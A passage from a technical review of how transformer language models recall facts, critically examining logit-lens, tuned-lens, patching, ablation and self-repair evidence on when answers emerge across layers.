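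The first token may also have little to do with the fact. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) gives a sample TruthfulQA question about whether tap water is safe to drink. The three options begin with "No", "It" and "Yes", and the correct one is "It depends on your current location." Gao's method would look for "It". A model could fail this test because it would phrase the correct answer as "That depends", or pass it without having learned anything about water. In Gao's example of late crystallization, the Eiffel Tower and "Paris", the first token does carry the fact, but in many of the measured answers it does not.

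Gao reports that the result holds at other thresholds, with 64.7 percent of answers still counted as late when the threshold is widened to the top hundred tokens. But this has the same problem, because answers that never reach the top hundred also count as late. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, the late rate is 98.2 percent, but Gao again doesn't report how many answers reached the final top ten.

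The sentiment control shows that the late rate can reach 100 percent when a model can't do the task. Gao had the models label film reviews as positive or negative. The late rate fell to 0.5 percent in Qwen2.5-7B and 2.0 percent in Mistral, but it was 49.5 percent in Llama and 100 percent in Pythia and Gemma. Gao says Pythia and Gemma can't classify sentiment without examples, and excludes them from the comparison for that reason. This is sensible, but the same reasoning applies to every TruthfulQA question that a model can't answer, and Gao keeps those in.

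The low rates in Qwen and Mistral also support the claim that late crystallization is specific to facts less strongly than Gao suggests. Sentiment labelling has only two permitted answers, and *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* found that models move both labels to the top of the ranking before choosing between them. The correct label can therefore enter the top ten early even if the model chooses it only in the last layer. A fairer control would use a non-factual task with as many possible answers as factual recall has.

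Gao's mean of 30.8 for Pythia-6.9B is also much later than that study's figure of about layer 15 for one-token facts that the same model recalled correctly, even though that study required the answer to rank first and Gao required only the top ten. The different questions and lenses used in the two studies may explain some of the gap, but Gao's inclusion of unanswered questions probably accounts for a large part of it.

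In a pilot, instruction tuning lowered Gao's rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 85.9 to 37.3 percent. Gao concludes that instruction tuning changes when knowledge appears. The rate could also have fallen because the tuned model starts its answers more like the reference answers do, so fewer reference answers are missing.

### The tuned lens, the normalisation and the heads

Gao offers several checks to show that late crystallization is not an artefact of the logit lens. The first repeats the measurement on Qwen2.5-7B with a tuned lens, trained on 2,000 text samples. The late rates are almost identical, at 85.9 and 85.7 percent, but the mean emergence points are 27.3 and 25.1. If x and y are the mean layers at which the remaining answers emerge under each lens, then

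$$0.859 \times 28 + 0.141x = 27.3 \quad\Rightarrow\quad x \approx 23$$

$$0.857 \times 28 + 0.143y = 25.1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad y \approx 8$$

For answers that appear before the last layer, the two lenses give emergence points that differ by about 15 layers. The lenses also mostly differ on which answers those are. Gao reports that both lenses give the same emergence point for 74.9 percent of the questions. If each lens's late answers were spread at random across the questions, 0.859 × 0.857, or 73.6 percent, of the questions would have late answers under both lenses, so the agreement is close to chance.

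The logit lens detects 115 answers before the last layer, and the tuned lens detects about 117. Given the 74.9 percent figure, at most 27 answers can be in both groups. The two lenses therefore have matching late rates even though they detect mostly different answers before the last layer.

The tuned lens's early answers may not be facts either. Trained lenses tend to rank common words first in early layers, so an answer that begins with "The" would enter the top ten there whatever the question.

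Another check removes the final normalisation before reading the ranking. The late rate and the mean emergence point stayed exactly the same, which Gao calls strong evidence that crystallization is "intrinsic to the residual stream". But this result was guaranteed if the ablation removed only the normalisation's division step. If the logits of "Paris", "Rome" and "Lyon" are 6, 4 and 1 after dividing by 2, they are 12, 8 and 2 without the division, and the order is the same. The learned multipliers γ could change the order, because they scale some entries of the vector more than others. The identical results suggest that the ablation left γ in place. Either way, the test does not show whether answers emerge early or late.

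Gao also multiplied the normalised vector by several constants. Factors of 0.5 and 0.8 changed nothing, as expected, but 1.5 raised the late rate to 95.7 percent. Scaling the vector multiplies every logit by the same positive number, which can't change the ranking of tokens, so the experiment must have altered something else that Gao doesn't identify. Gao takes the result to show that normalisation amplifies crystallization, but that doesn't follow.

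A factor of 1.2 also raised the number of multiple-choice questions answered correctly from 178 to 199 of the 817. Rescaling alone could cause this increase, because it makes the model more confident about every token, which changes the total probability of one multi-word answer relative to another.

Gao's last check tested whether the effect was concentrated in a few attention heads. In the layer where the answer emerged, Gao set each head's output to zero in turn and measured how far the correct token fell in the ranking. The Gini coefficient of these effects is 0 if all heads matter equally and approaches 1 if a single head accounts for everything. It was below 0.015 in all five models. In Qwen2.5-7B, the most influential tenth of the heads accounted for 7.3 percent of the total fall, compared with 7.1 percent for an exactly even split. Gao concludes that crystallization is a property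 of the whole residual stream and that no single head dominates it.

This is only weak evidence against the idea that a few heads supply the answer. For most questions, the layer tested is the last one only because it was assigned by default. If the answer never appeared, no head in that layer wrote it, and removing any of them would only move an unlikely token up or down the ranking. A small drop in logit can move a mid-ranked token down thousands of places, so the total may be mostly noise from questions the model couldn't answer.

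Different heads might also write different facts, in which case their effects would look even when added up over 817 questions. A Gini coefficient measures only how evenly the heads share an effect, so it would be just as low if no head in the layer mattered because the important ones were in earlier layers. Gao's preliminary tests on the smaller Pythia-1.4B give some support to the idea that the important heads are in earlier layers. After disturbing a prompt with noise, Gao restored the original output of one head at a time, and the two best heads, in layers 5 and 6 of 24, each undid 45 percent of the disturbance on average.

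Gao did not remove the MLP layers in this way. If the last layer's MLP wrote every answer, the heads in that layer would show the same even pattern.

The practical part of *MechLens* adds little to the case. Gao proposes that DoLa works better in models with a late rate above about 80 percent, and that adding a "truthful" steering vector to the activations works better below that. The comparison covers three models, and only one is above the threshold. Gao says DoLa's advantage grows steadily with the late rate, but the reported differences are −20.9 points for Mistral, −31.6 for Llama and +9.9 for Qwen, so the advantage falls before it rises. The difference in Qwen is also not statistically significant (p = 0.069).

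### What a trained lens finds in the same layers

Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, measured how much the logit lens misses in eight models from the Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They trained lenses of the tuned-lens type on 226 million tokens and tested them on held-out text. After the first layer, the trained lens ranked the model's final token first about 20 percent of the time in the two 32-billion-parameter models they plot, and they give 28 to 33 percent elsewhere in the paper. The logit lens did so about 1 percent of the time in the early layers.

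Lombardo and colleagues divide the network into three phases, based on how the directions that the trained lens reads change from layer to layer. On average, the phases take up 20, 59 and 21 percent of the depth. In the long middle phase, the trained lens's success rate rises to about 56 percent, while the logit lens's stays between 3 and 10 percent. The logit lens reaches 30 to 50 percent only in the last phase. With the logit lens alone, the prediction appears to arrive near the end, but the trained lens shows a steady rise from the first layer onwards.

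This is a serious problem for Gao's interpretation, especially since the 85.9 percent figure also comes from the Qwen2.5 family. At least some of the late jump must come from converting a prediction into a form the output matrix can use. Even under the logit lens, though, the jump spans about a fifth of the network, or around six layers in a 28-layer model, not just the last layer.

The logit lens figures are another reason to think that many of Gao's answers never appeared, even in the last layer. When Gao required the correct token to rank first instead of in the top ten, all 817 answers counted as late. But in the last phase, the token the model will output often ranks first in the logit lens before the last layer. If Qwen2.5-7B had regularly ranked the correct token first in its output, at least a few correct tokens should have ranked first a layer or two earlier.

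However, the study can't show that facts build up gradually. It used general text, where many tokens follow almost automatically from the previous one ("York" after "New"), and these probably account for much of the early success. The curves are also averages, and the trained lens may have predicted answers the model had not yet computed. Lombardo and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational.

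One of their findings fits part of the injection hypothesis. The vectors that layers add to the residual stream become up to ten times as long in the last phase, and the MLP layers add more than attention does in every model. Late MLP layers could well supply most of the final logit for a prediction that earlier layers had already made, although a long vector doesn't necessarily favour the answer.

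### Preferences between right and wrong answers

Two other studies from 2026 compare a correct answer with a specific wrong one, which avoids the problems with ranks. Marín (2026), in *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, used 300 prompts such as one about a medical emergency in the US that ends in "Dial:". The correct continuation is "911" and the wrong one is "999", the British number. Marín added one of the two to the prompt, ran the model, and used the logit lens at the position of the added token to calculate how the probability was divided between them:

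$$\kappa_l = \frac{e^{\text{lens}_l(\text{right})}}{e^{\text{lens}_l(\text{right})} + e^{\text{lens}_l(\text{wrong})}}$$

With the correct token added, the average share rose gradually from 0.5 to between 0.77 and 0.90 at about 80 percent of the depth. With the wrong token added, it fell as low as 0.08 in LLaMA-2 13B and Mistral 7B. Marín describes this as the model actively suppressing the right answer.

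The gradual rise doesn't establish accumulation, because it can't show when an answer arrives. The model has already read the answer, and the vector at that position serves to predict what comes next. Each run also ends up favouring the token it was given, so the lens may only be detecting the last token read, as it does in other models. Marín acknowledges that the method shows how models process a continuation rather than how they choose one.

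Marín got a more useful result by training simple classifiers to predict from the vector whether the added answer was correct. In LLaMA-2 13B, their accuracy peaked at 85 percent about a third of the way through the network and was 76 percent at the end. Well before the last layers, the vector seems to contain information relevant to judging the answer. But recognising a right answer may be easier than producing it, and the classifiers were less accurate on a subject they hadn't been trained on.

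*Wrong Before Right* (Deng, 2026) measures which answer a model favours in the layers before its final output. The main test uses 278 pairs of contexts that differ in a single element, such as a "not", that changes the right answer. Suppose one context says that a valve is open, the other says that it is not open, and the question is whether water can flow. Deng takes the lead of "yes" over "no" in the first context and subtracts its lead in the second, which cancels any general preference for one word. If a middle layer gives "yes" a lead of 3 in the first context and 4 in the second, the result is −1, so the layer slightly favours the wrong answers even though "yes" is ahead both times.

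In 17 models with up to 32 billion parameters, Deng found that middle layers often favour the wrong answer in this way and that later layers reverse it. This is good evidence that late layers can determine an answer, not just make an earlier result readable. But the reversal isn't usually confined to the very end. In the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, the last layer that favoured a different answer from the output was on average 55 to 59 percent of the way through the network.

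Deng also tested how much the final layers matter by zeroing everything that the last 15 percent of layers add, which is about four layers in a 28-layer model. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's accuracy on these pairs fell only from 98 to 95 percent. If the last layers supplied the evidence for the right answer, accuracy should have dropped to around chance.

The effect was much larger for some items. On a second set of pairs, which tests who did what to whom, 29.3 percent of answers changed among the third of items whose middle layers had leaned most towards the wrong answer, compared with 3.4 percent among the third that had leaned least.

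These tasks require the model to use information in the prompt, so the results may not apply to stored facts like the location of the Eiffel Tower. The test also compares only two candidates, so "yes" could still rank above "no" after the last layers are removed even if an unrelated token ranks above both.

Deng's results also cast doubt on Gao's ranking of model families. To check the logit lens, Deng moved vectors from the middle layers into a neutral prompt and checked which answer the model favoured. For Llama, the preference for the wrong answer was 0.72 under the logit lens but 0.023 under the transplant. Gao's comparison across families relies on the logit lens, so a large difference between Llama and Qwen may reflect how well the lens works on each model.

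## What happens when activations are replaced or removed

A lens can decode information that the model never uses. To test whether an activation affects the answer, researchers replace or remove it while the model runs and check whether the output changes. The results suggest that the model does much of its processing of a fact's subject well before the last layers, and that the final position receives information about the subject in the second half of the network. They are less informative about how many components then raise the answer's logit, partly because removing a component often leads researchers to underestimate its importance.

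### Patching, ablation and knockout on one prompt

Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris", and the same sentence about the Colosseum with "Rome". In activation patching, a researcher runs the Colosseum prompt but replaces one activation with its counterpart from the Eiffel Tower run, then lets the remaining layers run normally. If the output changes to "Paris", that activation was sufficient to change the answer, but only in combination with the later layers' processing and a prompt that already had a city as its natural completion.

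Ablation tests whether a component is necessary. The researcher runs the Eiffel Tower prompt and replaces one component's output with zeros, its average output, or its output on an unrelated prompt (resample ablation). If "Paris" is no longer the top prediction, the component was necessary on this prompt. Zeros are the crudest replacement because they can give later layers a vector unlike any that occurred in training, which may cause some of the damage.

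Attention knockout stops one position from attending to another while leaving the model's components in place. Each head computes its attention weights by applying a softmax to scores, so setting the final position's scores for the "Eiffel Tower" tokens to minus infinity makes those weights zero. If doing this in layers 20 to 28 makes "Paris" much less probable, information about the tower was moving directly from those tokens to the final position in those layers. Information that had already reached an intermediate word such as "is" would still reach the final position.

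Patching tests whether a head's output is sufficient to produce an answer, while ablation tests whether it is necessary, so the two can give different results. If two heads each supply enough evidence for "Paris", patching in either head's output produces the answer, but removing either one alone changes nothing. A head that looks unimportant under ablation may still have supplied the answer. If the answer requires both heads, patching in only one does nothing, but removing either one loses the answer.

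### Causal tracing and the three-step account

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) used patching to look for the activations that contribute to factual answers in the 48-layer GPT-2 XL. The method, causal tracing, runs each prompt three times. The first run is normal. In the second, random noise added to the subject's embeddings hides which subject the prompt is about. The third run keeps the noise but restores one activation from the first run. The indirect effect of that activation is the probability of the correct answer in the third run minus its probability in the second.

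For a prompt about the Space Needle, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports that the probability of "Seattle" is 0.923 in the normal run and 0.001 in the run with noise. If restoring one activation in the noisy run raised that probability from 0.001 to 0.401, the indirect effect would be 0.4.

Across 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the vector after layer 15 at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 points, almost half the loss. When Meng and colleagues restored the outputs of MLP and attention layers separately at that position, the MLP effect peaked at 6.6 points and the attention effect at 1.6.

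They also found large effects at the final position in the last layers, which they called unsurprising. Restoring the final position's vector after the last layer reproduces the normal output exactly, regardless of how the model computed that vector.

They hypothesized that the middle MLP layers add up information about the subject and that attention in higher layers copies the sum to the final position. If so, late attention could write most of the evidence for "Seattle" even though the knowledge came from many earlier additions.

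*Does Localization Inform Editing?* points out that causal tracing in practice restores several adjacent layers at a time, ten in the Space Needle example, so the peak at layer 15 doesn't identify a single layer that stores the fact. The emphasis on MLP layers may also not generalise across models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* found that in Qwen-based models, early attention layers contributed more than MLP layers at the subject's last token.

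Causal tracing shows where useful information is, but not when it moves. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, used attention knockout to study this movement in GPT-2 XL and the 28-layer GPT-J, with about 1,200 correctly answered prompts for each. They blocked attention in windows of nine layers in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. Blocking the final position from reading the subject in a window of middle-to-upper layers cut the answer's probability by up to 60 percent. Blocking it from reading the other words, which express the relation ("is in the city of"), cut the probability by 35 to 45 percent, and this effect peaked in earlier layers.

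Geva and colleagues describe recall in three steps. First, early layers add many facts about the subject to the vector at the subject's last token. Next, information about the relation reaches the final position. Then attention at that position extracts the one fact that matches the relation.

The evidence for enrichment comes from the logit lens. Geva and colleagues took the 50 top-ranked tokens at the subject's last position and counted how many appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. For "Iron Man", the top tokens included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". The average share of tokens that appeared in those paragraphs rose through the layers to nearly half. In GPT-2 XL, zeroing ten consecutive early MLP layers at that position reduced this share by about 88 percent, while zeroing attention reduced it by less than 30 percent.

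One test for extraction applied the output matrix to what each attention layer added at the final position and checked whether the top token was the model's eventual answer. In GPT-2 XL, at least one attention layer passed this test on 68.2 percent of prompts, compared with 31.3 percent for MLP layers. Blocking the final position from reading the subject lowered the attention figure to 30.2 percent.

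These percentages are shares of prompts, not of the logit, so they don't mean that attention supplied two thirds of the evidence. They still give a rough idea of how concentrated the effect is. On average, 2.15 attention layers passed the test per prompt, or about three if we exclude prompts where none passed. That is few enough to fit the injection hypothesis, although each layer contains 25 heads.

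Attention heads may store some factual knowledge themselves, in addition to copying it from the subject's vector. When an attention layer ranked the answer first, the answer's average rank in the subject's vector was only about 1,000. The logit lens may have missed information written in other directions, but the heads' weights also suggest that they store knowledge. In 30.2 percent of extraction events in GPT-2 XL and 39.3 percent in GPT-J, at least one head's weights mapped a subject token to the answer, ranking it in the top ten.

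### When the relation and the entity take control

In *Relation Before Entity*, Agarwal (2026) measured the order of the last two steps by patching the final position. Agarwal used eight kinds of prompt, asking for capitals, official languages, past tenses, present participles, plurals, opposites, comparatives and chemical symbols. The "entity" is whatever the prompt is about, such as France, "walk" or gold.

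Each test copies the final position's vector from one prompt (the donor) into another (the receiver) at the same layer. In the relation test, the receiver asks for the capital of France and the donor asks for the language of France. The test succeeds if the output changes from "Paris" to "French", meaning that the relation in the copied vector controls the output. In the entity test, the donor asks for the capital of Japan, and the test succeeds if the output changes to "Tokyo". Agarwal defines the start of control as the first tested layer where the success rate exceeds 40 percent and stays above it at the next tested layer.

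| Model | Layers | Relation takes control | Entity takes control | Gap | Gap at a 50% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | layer 6 | layer 18 | 12 | 4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | layer 10 | layer 20 | 10 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | layer 16 | layer 32 | 16 | 10 |
| Phi-2 | 32 | layer 14 | layer 24 | 10 | 6 |

The gap of 10 to 16 layers is 31 to 44 percent of each model's depth. The paper calls these "tested layers", but it tested only every other layer, so the figures are differences in layer number. The relation came first in all four models at every threshold from 20 to 50 percent. The size of the gap is less certain, since raising the threshold to 50 percent shrinks it to 4–10 layers.

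In the relation test, "French" is also the donor's own answer, so the patch might have copied that answer without transferring the relation. Agarwal therefore used a donor prompt about the language of Japan. With this donor, the patch should produce "French" if it transfers the relation and "Japanese" if it copies the answer. At the best middle layer in each model, 79 to 86 percent of outputs matched the donor's relation applied to the receiver's entity, and at most 11 percent matched the donor's answer. So at that depth, the final position already represents something like "name the language" but does not yet determine which country's language to name.

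In a separate competition experiment, both the relation and the entity differed between the prompts. The relation dominated in the middle layers, and what Agarwal calls the entity dominated in the late layers. In every model, the switch came within two layers of the entity's onset. This experiment uses the same arrangement of prompts as the "French" or "Japanese" control, so the two should agree, though Agarwal treats their match as further confirmation.

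The label "entity wins" is also a little misleading, because the late patch transfers the donor's whole answer. If it had transferred only the entity, a prompt about the capital of France would have produced "Tokyo". It produced "Japanese", which also requires the donor's relation.

A steering experiment found a similar order. Adding a vector for a relation in the middle layers changed the output as intended in 62 to 77 percent of cases. Adding a vector for an entity worked in only 1 to 25 percent of cases in the middle layers, but in 43 to 95 percent in late layers.

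### Available early, in control late

The model has information about the entity before that information reaches the final position. Agarwal compared patching at the final position with patching at the entity's own token, using 83 pairs of prompts. In early and middle layers, patching the entity's token, for example by replacing the vector at "France" with the one at "Japan", switched the answer to the other prompt's ("Tokyo") in 90 to 100 percent of cases. Patching the final position did so in 2 of the 83 pairs (2.4 percent). Late in the network, patching the final position switched the answer in 88 to 97 percent of cases, and patching the entity's token did so in 2 to 4 percent.

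This pattern makes sense if, in between, attention moves the information from "France" to the final position. Before the move, a change at "France" affects what later heads read, while the final position holds nothing specific to France for a patch to replace. After the move, the final position already holds the information, so a change at "France" comes too late to affect the answer.

The experiment doesn't quite show what Agarwal concludes, that the delay is one of "routing, not delayed knowledge". Replacing the vector at "France" in the first layers is almost the same as typing "Japan" into the prompt, so it shows that the model can still use the new country, but not whether anything at that position already encodes "Tokyo". A later head or MLP layer could perform the step from country to capital.

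A patching experiment can also show a sudden switch when the answer was built up gradually. For example, each layer of a ten-layer model might add 1 to the correct answer's lead at the final position. If a researcher copies that position's vector from the Japan prompt into the France prompt after some layer, the remaining layers still read "France" and each add 1 to the lead of "Paris".

| Patch after layer | Lead of "Tokyo" in the copied vector | Added later for "Paris" | Final lead of "Tokyo" | Output |
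|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 8 | −6 | Paris |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | −2 | Paris |
| 6 | 6 | 4 | +2 | Tokyo |
| 8 | 8 | 2 | +6 | Tokyo |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | +10 | Tokyo |

The output switches when the patch moves from layer 4 to layer 6, even though every layer contributed equally. The patches at layers 2 and 4 fail because later layers outweigh the evidence for "Tokyo" at the final position, so these failures don't show that the evidence was absent. The patch at layer 10 would work even if the model had finished building the answer at layer 3.

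For the same reason, two of Agarwal's results would be expected of any transformer near its output, whichever hypothesis is true. Vectors from unrelated prompts could also overwrite the answer late in the models, in 92 to 97 percent of cases at the peak. Random vectors almost never produced any of the answers that Agarwal counted as a win for the relation or the entity.

The location of the switch is more informative because, in the simple model, it marks the halfway point of the evidence. The output changes once the evidence already collected exceeds what the remaining layers will add. In Agarwal's models, the switch occurred at about 63 to 89 percent of the depth. If contributions add up in roughly this way, more than half of the evidence that separates Paris from Tokyo arrives in the second half of the network, and in Qwen2.5-3B much of it arrives in the last few layers. This gives some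 support to the injection hypothesis's claim about timing, but several dozen components could be involved.

### How much late attention matters

*Attend First, Consolidate Later* tested whether the upper layers still need to read earlier tokens by replacing the vectors at all previous positions with random ones after a chosen layer. On 194 questions about capitals, Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Yi-6B performed as well as usual when the replacement came in roughly the last 30 percent of the layers. When it came much earlier, they performed at chance. Skipping the attention blocks in the upper layers had a similar effect to replacing the vectors.

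On these questions, the last third of the network can't depend on heads that fetch the capital from the country's position. If these layers add evidence for the answer, they must draw it from information already at the final position, most likely through their MLPs. The logit of "Paris" could still jump late, but a late attention head is unlikely to be the source in these three models.

The result depends on the task. On single-digit sums such as "1+2+3=", the accuracy of Llemma-7B, a language model for mathematics, fell to chance no matter which layer the study began skipping attention from. Scrambling the vectors at earlier positions was harmless only in the last 10 percent of its layers. When the answer was a phrase in an accompanying paragraph, Mistral 7B needed earlier positions to keep updating until layer 30 of 32. Late attention evidently matters more when the model has to gather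 its answer from the prompt.

### Several routes to one fact

Agarwal's experiment doesn't show how many layers the model needs to process the entity's own vector. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, measured this on 2,000 correctly answered prompts per model, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" (German). They froze the vectors at the entity's tokens after a given layer, so that every later layer read the same version, and looked for the earliest layer at which the model still answered correctly. On average it was layer 4.6 of 32 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and layer 8.0 of 36 in Qwen3 8B.

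They then looked for the layers that the entity's vector had to pass through before that point. The other layers received vectors from a prompt about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. If the output was still "German", the model didn't need those layers to process Merkel's name. The resulting paths averaged 5.9 steps in LLaMA and 8.0 in Qwen, counting the embedding as a step. A third of the LLaMA paths and 79 percent of the Qwen paths skipped at least one layer.

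Most facts therefore needed several layers of processing at the entity's position. When Hochman and colleagues allowed the search to continue into later layers, they found a different working path for 80 percent of LLaMA prompts and 83 percent of Qwen prompts. These paths were longer and ended on average at layers 14 and 18, respectively. In about a third of prompts, the start of one path could be joined to the end of the other.

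It is less clear whether the model normally uses the second path. Hochman and colleagues acknowledge that it may be a leftover of training that only an intervention reveals. The path's depth also depends on the method. When they inserted copies of Merkel's own earlier vectors instead of vectors from the Bill Gates prompt, the alternative paths ended three to four layers later.

Their claim that the fact is "fully available" after the early layers is also stronger than the experiment supports. Freezing the entity's vector stops further processing only at that position, while all the later heads and MLP layers still run at the final position. The frozen vector may identify Angela Merkel without containing "German", in which case a later component would supply the connection. This is a realistic possibility because Geva and colleagues found that some heads' weights contain such connections.

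Some entities seem to have a much more compact representation. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for MLP neurons that respond strongly and consistently to one entity across different prompts. They tested 200 popular entities in seven models. In Qwen2.5-7B, where the results were clearest, the best neuron for 99 percent of the entities was in layers 0 to 5. The neuron for Barack Obama also responded to most misspellings and rephrasings of his name.

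Multiplying that neuron's activation by −3 reduced a normalised score for recalling facts about Obama from 1.0 to 0.12, while the score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. The same kind of intervention selectively damaged recall for 131 of the 200 entities. Yona and colleagues describe this as evidence of necessity, but a negative multiplier reverses the neuron's effect rather than just removing it, so the result doesn't show how well the model would recall facts about Obama if the neuron's activation were set to zero.

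They also tried the reverse, replacing the entity's name with "X", giving that position an average entity vector, and setting one neuron to the value it normally has for the missing entity. On 109 questions that the model could answer with the name present, the correct answer's first token entered the top five in 63.3 percent of cases, compared with 1.8 percent when they set no neuron or set another entity's neuron. They chose the strength separately for each entity, which probably made the result look somewhat better than a fixed strength would have.

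A single neuron can thus be enough for Qwen2.5-7B to identify the entity a question is about. This is consistent with Hochman's experiment, which needed several layers, because here all the later layers could still process the neuron's output. This is not answer injection, because the neuron acts near the start of the network, at the entity's position, and the same neuron can be used for questions about a person's spouse and birthplace. Effects in the other six models were weaker, and some entities had no reliable neuron even in Qwen2.5-7B.

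### Deleting and swapping whole layers

If one late layer inserted most answers, deleting it should severely reduce accuracy. Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models. The models kept 72 to 95 percent of their top-1 accuracy. But changing the first layer was catastrophic in every model, and changes near the end did more damage than changes in the middle.

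Swapping two neighbouring middle layers did less harm than deleting one. One would expect this if the layers add fairly independent contributions to a running total, since the order of additions doesn't affect a sum. It would be harder to explain if each layer depended on a precise result from the one before.

However, Lad and colleagues measured this on ordinary text, where few tokens require a specific fact. If 5 percent of the tokens were factual answers and one layer supplied all of them, deleting that layer would still leave 95 percent of the predictions unchanged. The experiment is therefore good evidence that prediction in general is spread over many layers, but much weaker evidence that factual recall is.

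From these results and several other measurements, Lad and colleagues propose four overlapping stages. The first layers combine word fragments into words and names. The next layers build features such as the meaning of a word in context. From about the middle of the network, many components jointly turn these features into predictions. The final layers sharpen the result by suppressing unlikely tokens. If the last stage works as they describe, some of the late rise in the lead of "Paris" over "Rome" could come from components that lower "Rome" without adding new evidence about the Eiffel Tower.

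### How self-repair hides a component's contribution

Removing a component can have a surprisingly small effect because later components change their output in response. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this self-repair in a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla, using 1,209 factual prompts. They compared each layer's direct effect, as measured by direct logit attribution, with the drop in the logit when they removed that layer.

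The drop was often smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because removal also deprives later layers of an input. In one example, removing attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to add more to the answer. In the middle layers, such changes restored about 70 percent of the lost logit.

Suppose three attention layers each add 2 to the logit of "Paris", for a total of 6, and later components restore 70 percent of any single loss. Removing one layer then lowers the logit by only 0.6. A researcher who removes each layer in turn and adds up the drops gets 1.8, and may conclude that the other 4.2 came from many small contributions elsewhere. Self-repair can therefore make concentrated injection look like gradual accumulation. This is another reason to be careful with Gao's evenly spread head effects, which were also measured by removing one head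 at a time. Removing all three layers together would be a better test, since they could no longer compensate for one another.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed individual heads in several model families on ordinary text. In their example, removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2, so the rest of the model has repaired 0.3. The amount of repair they measured varied widely from token to token, and removing a helpful head sometimes raised the correct token's logit. Researchers therefore can't correct for self-repair by multiplying every result by a fixed factor.

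Some of the repair needs no response from any later head or MLP layer. Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream's vector, so the final normalisation divides by a smaller σ and every remaining contribution grows. If σ′ is the value after removal and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect, then for a head with no later components

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

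If a head contributed 0.5 to a logit of 15, and removing it lowers σ enough to make the ratio 1.02, the logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. The 2 percent rescaling therefore hides more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation may account for about 30 percent of self-repair. But rescaling also raises the logit of "Rome". If "Paris" leads by 2, the same rescaling adds only 0.04 to its lead, so measuring the lead over a specific alternative answer avoids most of this problem.

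The remaining self-repair can happen in two ways. Another head may start supplying the answer, or an MLP layer that was cancelling part of the removed head's output may stop when that output disappears. Both can produce the same measurements, but they have different implications for what the removed head contributed.

| Contribution to "Paris" | Backup head | Cancelling MLP layer |
|---|---|---|
| First head, before removal | +2.0 | +2.0 |
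| Other component, before removal | 0 | −1.4 |
| Total before | +2.0 | +0.6 |
| Other component, after removal | +1.4 | 0 |
| Total after | +1.4 | 0 |
| Drop in the logit | 0.6 | 0.6 |

If a backup head compensates for the removal, the first head did supply 2.0, and removing it understates its contribution by 1.4. If an MLP layer normally cancels part of the head's output, the head's net contribution was only ever 0.6, so removal measures it correctly and the +2.0 overstates it.

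McGrath and colleagues found that when they removed a layer, attention in later layers changed and later MLP layers cancelled less than before. The changes in attention played a larger part when the removed layer was earlier in the network, but by layer 23 nearly all of the response came from the MLP layers. Removing a single component is therefore most likely to understate its contribution when it is in the earlier part of the network.

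Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that cancellation is the general explanation. They changed an important neuron's signal in steps, from its normal value to its value on a prompt with the opposite answer, rather than removing it all at once. A backup that switches on only after damage should do nothing at first and then respond abruptly. Of the 81 later neurons and other directions they tested in four models, 68 responded linearly, and 52 of those had been opposing the signal in proportion to its strength.

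This is good evidence that much of the apparent repair is already present in the undamaged model. But Ahmad and colleagues asked the models to judge whether statements were true or false, and chose directions that write words related to truth or falsity. The share of opposing components could be quite different when a model recalls a fact, such as the Eiffel Tower's location.

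## Attention heads that write the answer

The patching experiments suggest that attention brings information about the subject to the final position in the second half of the network. If a few heads move most of this information, and their output already favours "Paris" over "Rome", the injection hypothesis is right about how few components supply the answer. Researchers have found heads that come close to this on narrow tasks, such as naming an athlete's sport. On a wider range of facts, the answer tends to score highest because several heads each supply part of what distinguishes it from other candidates.

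### What one head adds to a token's logit

A head's output at the final position is a weighted sum over the positions it attends to, so its contribution to a token's logit also has one term per position:

$$\text{logit}_h(t) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\sum_{j} A_j\,(W_O W_V\,\hat{x}_j)\cdot u_t$$

Here x̂ with index j is the normalised vector that the head reads at position j, A with index j is the attention weight that the final position gives to j, and W with indices V and O are the head's value and output matrices. As before, σ comes from the final normalisation and u is the token's column in the output matrix. (The formula leaves out the learned γ and β and the subtraction of the mean.)

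Suppose the two matrices turn the vector at "Tower" into one that scores 10 for "Paris", the head gives "Tower" a weight of 0.6, and σ is 2. The head then adds 3 to the logit of "Paris". With a weight of 0.1, it would add only 0.5. The matrices stay the same on every prompt, so a head's contribution varies only with its attention weights and the vectors it reads.

If the head only moves a location that earlier layers wrote at the "Tower" token, the same matrices would work for the Louvre, but if it supplies the fact itself, its matrices would have to contain a separate connection for every landmark.

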